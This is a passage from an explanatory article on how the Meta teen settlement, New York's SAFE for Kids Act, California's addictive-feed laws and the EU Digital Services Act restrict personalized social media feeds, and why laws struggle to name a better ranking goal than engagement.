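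Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* lists the main changes for users under 18:

- a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, not counting messages, which parents can extend
- no access to feeds, Stories or Reels between midnight and 6 am by default
- silence for most notifications at night and during school hours
- a pause after 15 minutes of continuous use
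- hidden like counts by default.

Meta can keep its personalized recommendations and the algorithms behind its main feeds. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed of the accounts they follow, and parents who use Meta's supervision tools can make it the default.

When Meta hid like counts by default, far more users left them hidden than chose to hide them when it was optional. The settlement makes the chronological feed an option, not the default, so few teenagers will probably use it unless their parents turn it on.

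The two-hour limit removes Meta's incentive to extend the heaviest use, but it doesn't change the ranking score. A more gripping feed can't add time for a teenager who already uses the apps for two hours, but it can add up to 80 minutes for one who uses them for 40. Even at the limit, the feed can still favour posts that draw angry comments.

The 15-minute pauses could also produce evidence about why teenagers stay on the app. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, if many people leave after a suggested break, that is a sign that impulse was keeping them there. Meta will be able to see how many teenagers close the app at a pause, but outsiders will learn this only if Meta publishes the figures.

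Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Neither had done so by early November, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* (2026).

### New York: a limit on the data behind a feed

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act became law in June 2024, but it couldn't take effect until the state's attorney general had written detailed rules, which she released on 28 July 2026. The act takes effect on 25 January 2027, and, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes Rules For The SAFE For Kids Act*, the attorney general can sue companies under it only after 24 July 2027.

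According to Hunton's *New York Attorney General Releases Final Rules for SAFE for Kids Act* (2026), a feed is addictive if it shows several pieces of media that users have made or shared, and selects or orders them using either data persistently linked to the user or her device, or her past interactions with other people's posts. Search results, private messages and posts that she has expressly asked for don't count. The act covers platforms whose monthly users spend at least 20% of their time on such feeds over any six months, with exemptions for small platforms.

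Minors will see only posts from accounts they follow or have selected, in a set order such as newest first, unless a parent consents to the personalized feed. If the parent refuses, the platform must still let the minor use the rest of the service, according to Mondaq's *New York’s Final Rules For Kids Set A New Benchmark* (2026). Platforms also can't send minors notifications between midnight and 6 am without a parent's consent. Each violation can cost up to $5,000.

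The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James and Governor Hochul Release Final SAFE for Kids Act* describes addictive feeds as designed to keep people using a platform. But the legal test doesn't mention engagement or any other goal. Four invented feeds for a 15-year-old illustrate the consequences, on a plain reading of the definition.

| How the feed orders posts | Uses her data | Addictive feed |
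|---|---|---|
| By how likely she is to comment | yes | yes |
| By how likely she is to call a post worth her time | yes | yes |
| The same list for everyone, most-commented posts first | no | no |
| Posts from accounts she follows, newest first | no | no |

The second feed is designed to serve her stated preferences, but it requires a parent's consent. The definition doesn't cover the third feed, which promotes whatever provokes the most comments from the public. If the definition were meant to regulate what feeds optimize for, it would be badly drawn.

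It is easier to defend as a rule about data. Outsiders have struggled to find out what X's feed optimizes, even with hundreds of thousands of lines of published code. A regulator could more easily test whether a feed uses someone's viewing history, by giving two new accounts different histories and comparing what they see. The chronological default should also reduce the time teenagers spend on the apps, if they respond like the adults in the 2020 experiments.

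### California: whether a feed is speech

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) also restricts feeds built from a user's past behaviour. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that platforms need verifiable parental consent to give a minor such a feed. They must switch off personalization by default and limit a minor's default feed to one hour a day. By 2027, they must also assess whether each user is a minor.

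The law has so far survived its main legal challenges. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit largely rejected a challenge by NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies. *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026) describes that decision as upholding the law, though Johnson advises an organization that supports such laws. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases, and on 5 August 2026 federal judge Edward Davila refused to block the restrictions while the litigation continues.

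The dispute is about whether ranking posts is a form of editing, which the First Amendment protects. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) treats it as editing and presents the company's feeds as the work of employees who write content policies or design algorithms to curate posts. Davila disagreed, writing that a personalized feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". In his example, a platform shows someone cat videos because a model predicts that she will watch them, not because the company thinks cats are good. A ban on self-harm content is different because it expresses a value judgment.

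His distinction fits a score made only of predicted clicks and watch time, but it fits real feeds less well because many also include terms for quality or trustworthiness, which reflect the company's judgment. YouTube, for example, gives its ratings of news and science videos priority over watch time. A court would have to decide how much of this judgment is enough for a feed to count as speech.

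If the distinction survives on appeal, a company that ranked by its own idea of what is worth reading would have a stronger claim to protection than one that ranked by predicted behaviour. That could be a useful side effect, but a company could also add a small quality term to its ranking formula mainly to satisfy a court.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raises a separate objection on behalf of users. In a brief described in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026), it argues that teenagers have their own right to receive what other users say, and that recommendations help them find it. This argument applies even if the feed itself expresses nothing. A teenager who doesn't yet know which accounts to follow would lose the most from a feed limited to accounts she follows, though she could still search.

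The companies appealed Davila's decision. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that in October the state was still urging the Ninth Circuit to uphold the restrictions, arguing that personalized feeds are habit-forming and harm children.

A second, stricter California law, AB 1709, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, bars platforms from giving users under 16 an addictive feed or autoplay from 1 January 2027. *Meta, Google, and TikTok sue California AG over teen social media law* (Silberling) reports fines of up to $50,000 for each affected user. Google, Meta and TikTok sued on 4 November, and no court had ruled by 6 November. The companies say the law violates the First Amendment, conflicts with Section 230 and overrides parents' choices. Meta's spokesperson said the law lets the government dictate how people organize and share ideas, according to *Meta, TikTok, Google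 sue to block California teen social media law* (Katzenberger and Mak).

### The European Union: an option and a duty to assess risks

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies to adults as well as minors. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use *profiling*, meaning automated processing of people's personal data to predict things such as their interests or behaviour. Like New York's law, this restricts the data a recommender can use. But platforms can keep the profiled feed as the default, so the rule's effect depends on how many people look for the alternative.

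Articles 34 and 35 come closer to regulating the recommender's objective. They require the same platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to mental wellbeing. Platforms must consider how their recommenders contribute to these risks, and the act lists adapting them as one remedy. In February 2026, the European Commission, which enforces these duties, preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the act. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalized recommender, and suggested that TikTok would have to change its basic design. TikTok rejected the finding.

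European regulators can therefore require changes to the ranking itself, something the New Mexico judge believed he couldn't do. The company still chooses what the new ranking optimizes for, but the Commission judges whether the risk has gone down.

### The difficulty of naming a better target

These laws, orders and settlements limit the data a feed can use, the features around it, or the time people spend on it. None requires a platform to replace engagement with another ranking goal, such as wellbeing or survey answers. Free speech law is part of the reason in the United States, but a legislature would also have to define the new goal.

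California had this problem with another law, its Age-Appropriate Design Code. Parts of the code required companies to use children's data in the children's "best interests" and not in ways that were materially detrimental to them. In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit found these requirements unconstitutionally vague. According to Johnson, the court thought businesses had no clear way to know whether sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings counted as a material detriment.

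A law that told platforms to rank for children's wellbeing would probably also fail because it is too vague. Lawmakers could name a specific measure instead, such as the share of teenagers who say in a survey that they are glad of the time they spent on the platform. But that share would be a proxy for wellbeing with legal penalties attached, and a company could raise it by choosing when to ask. A regulator could make this harder by running the survey itself and changing the questions each year, although companies would then have less warning of what they had to achieve.
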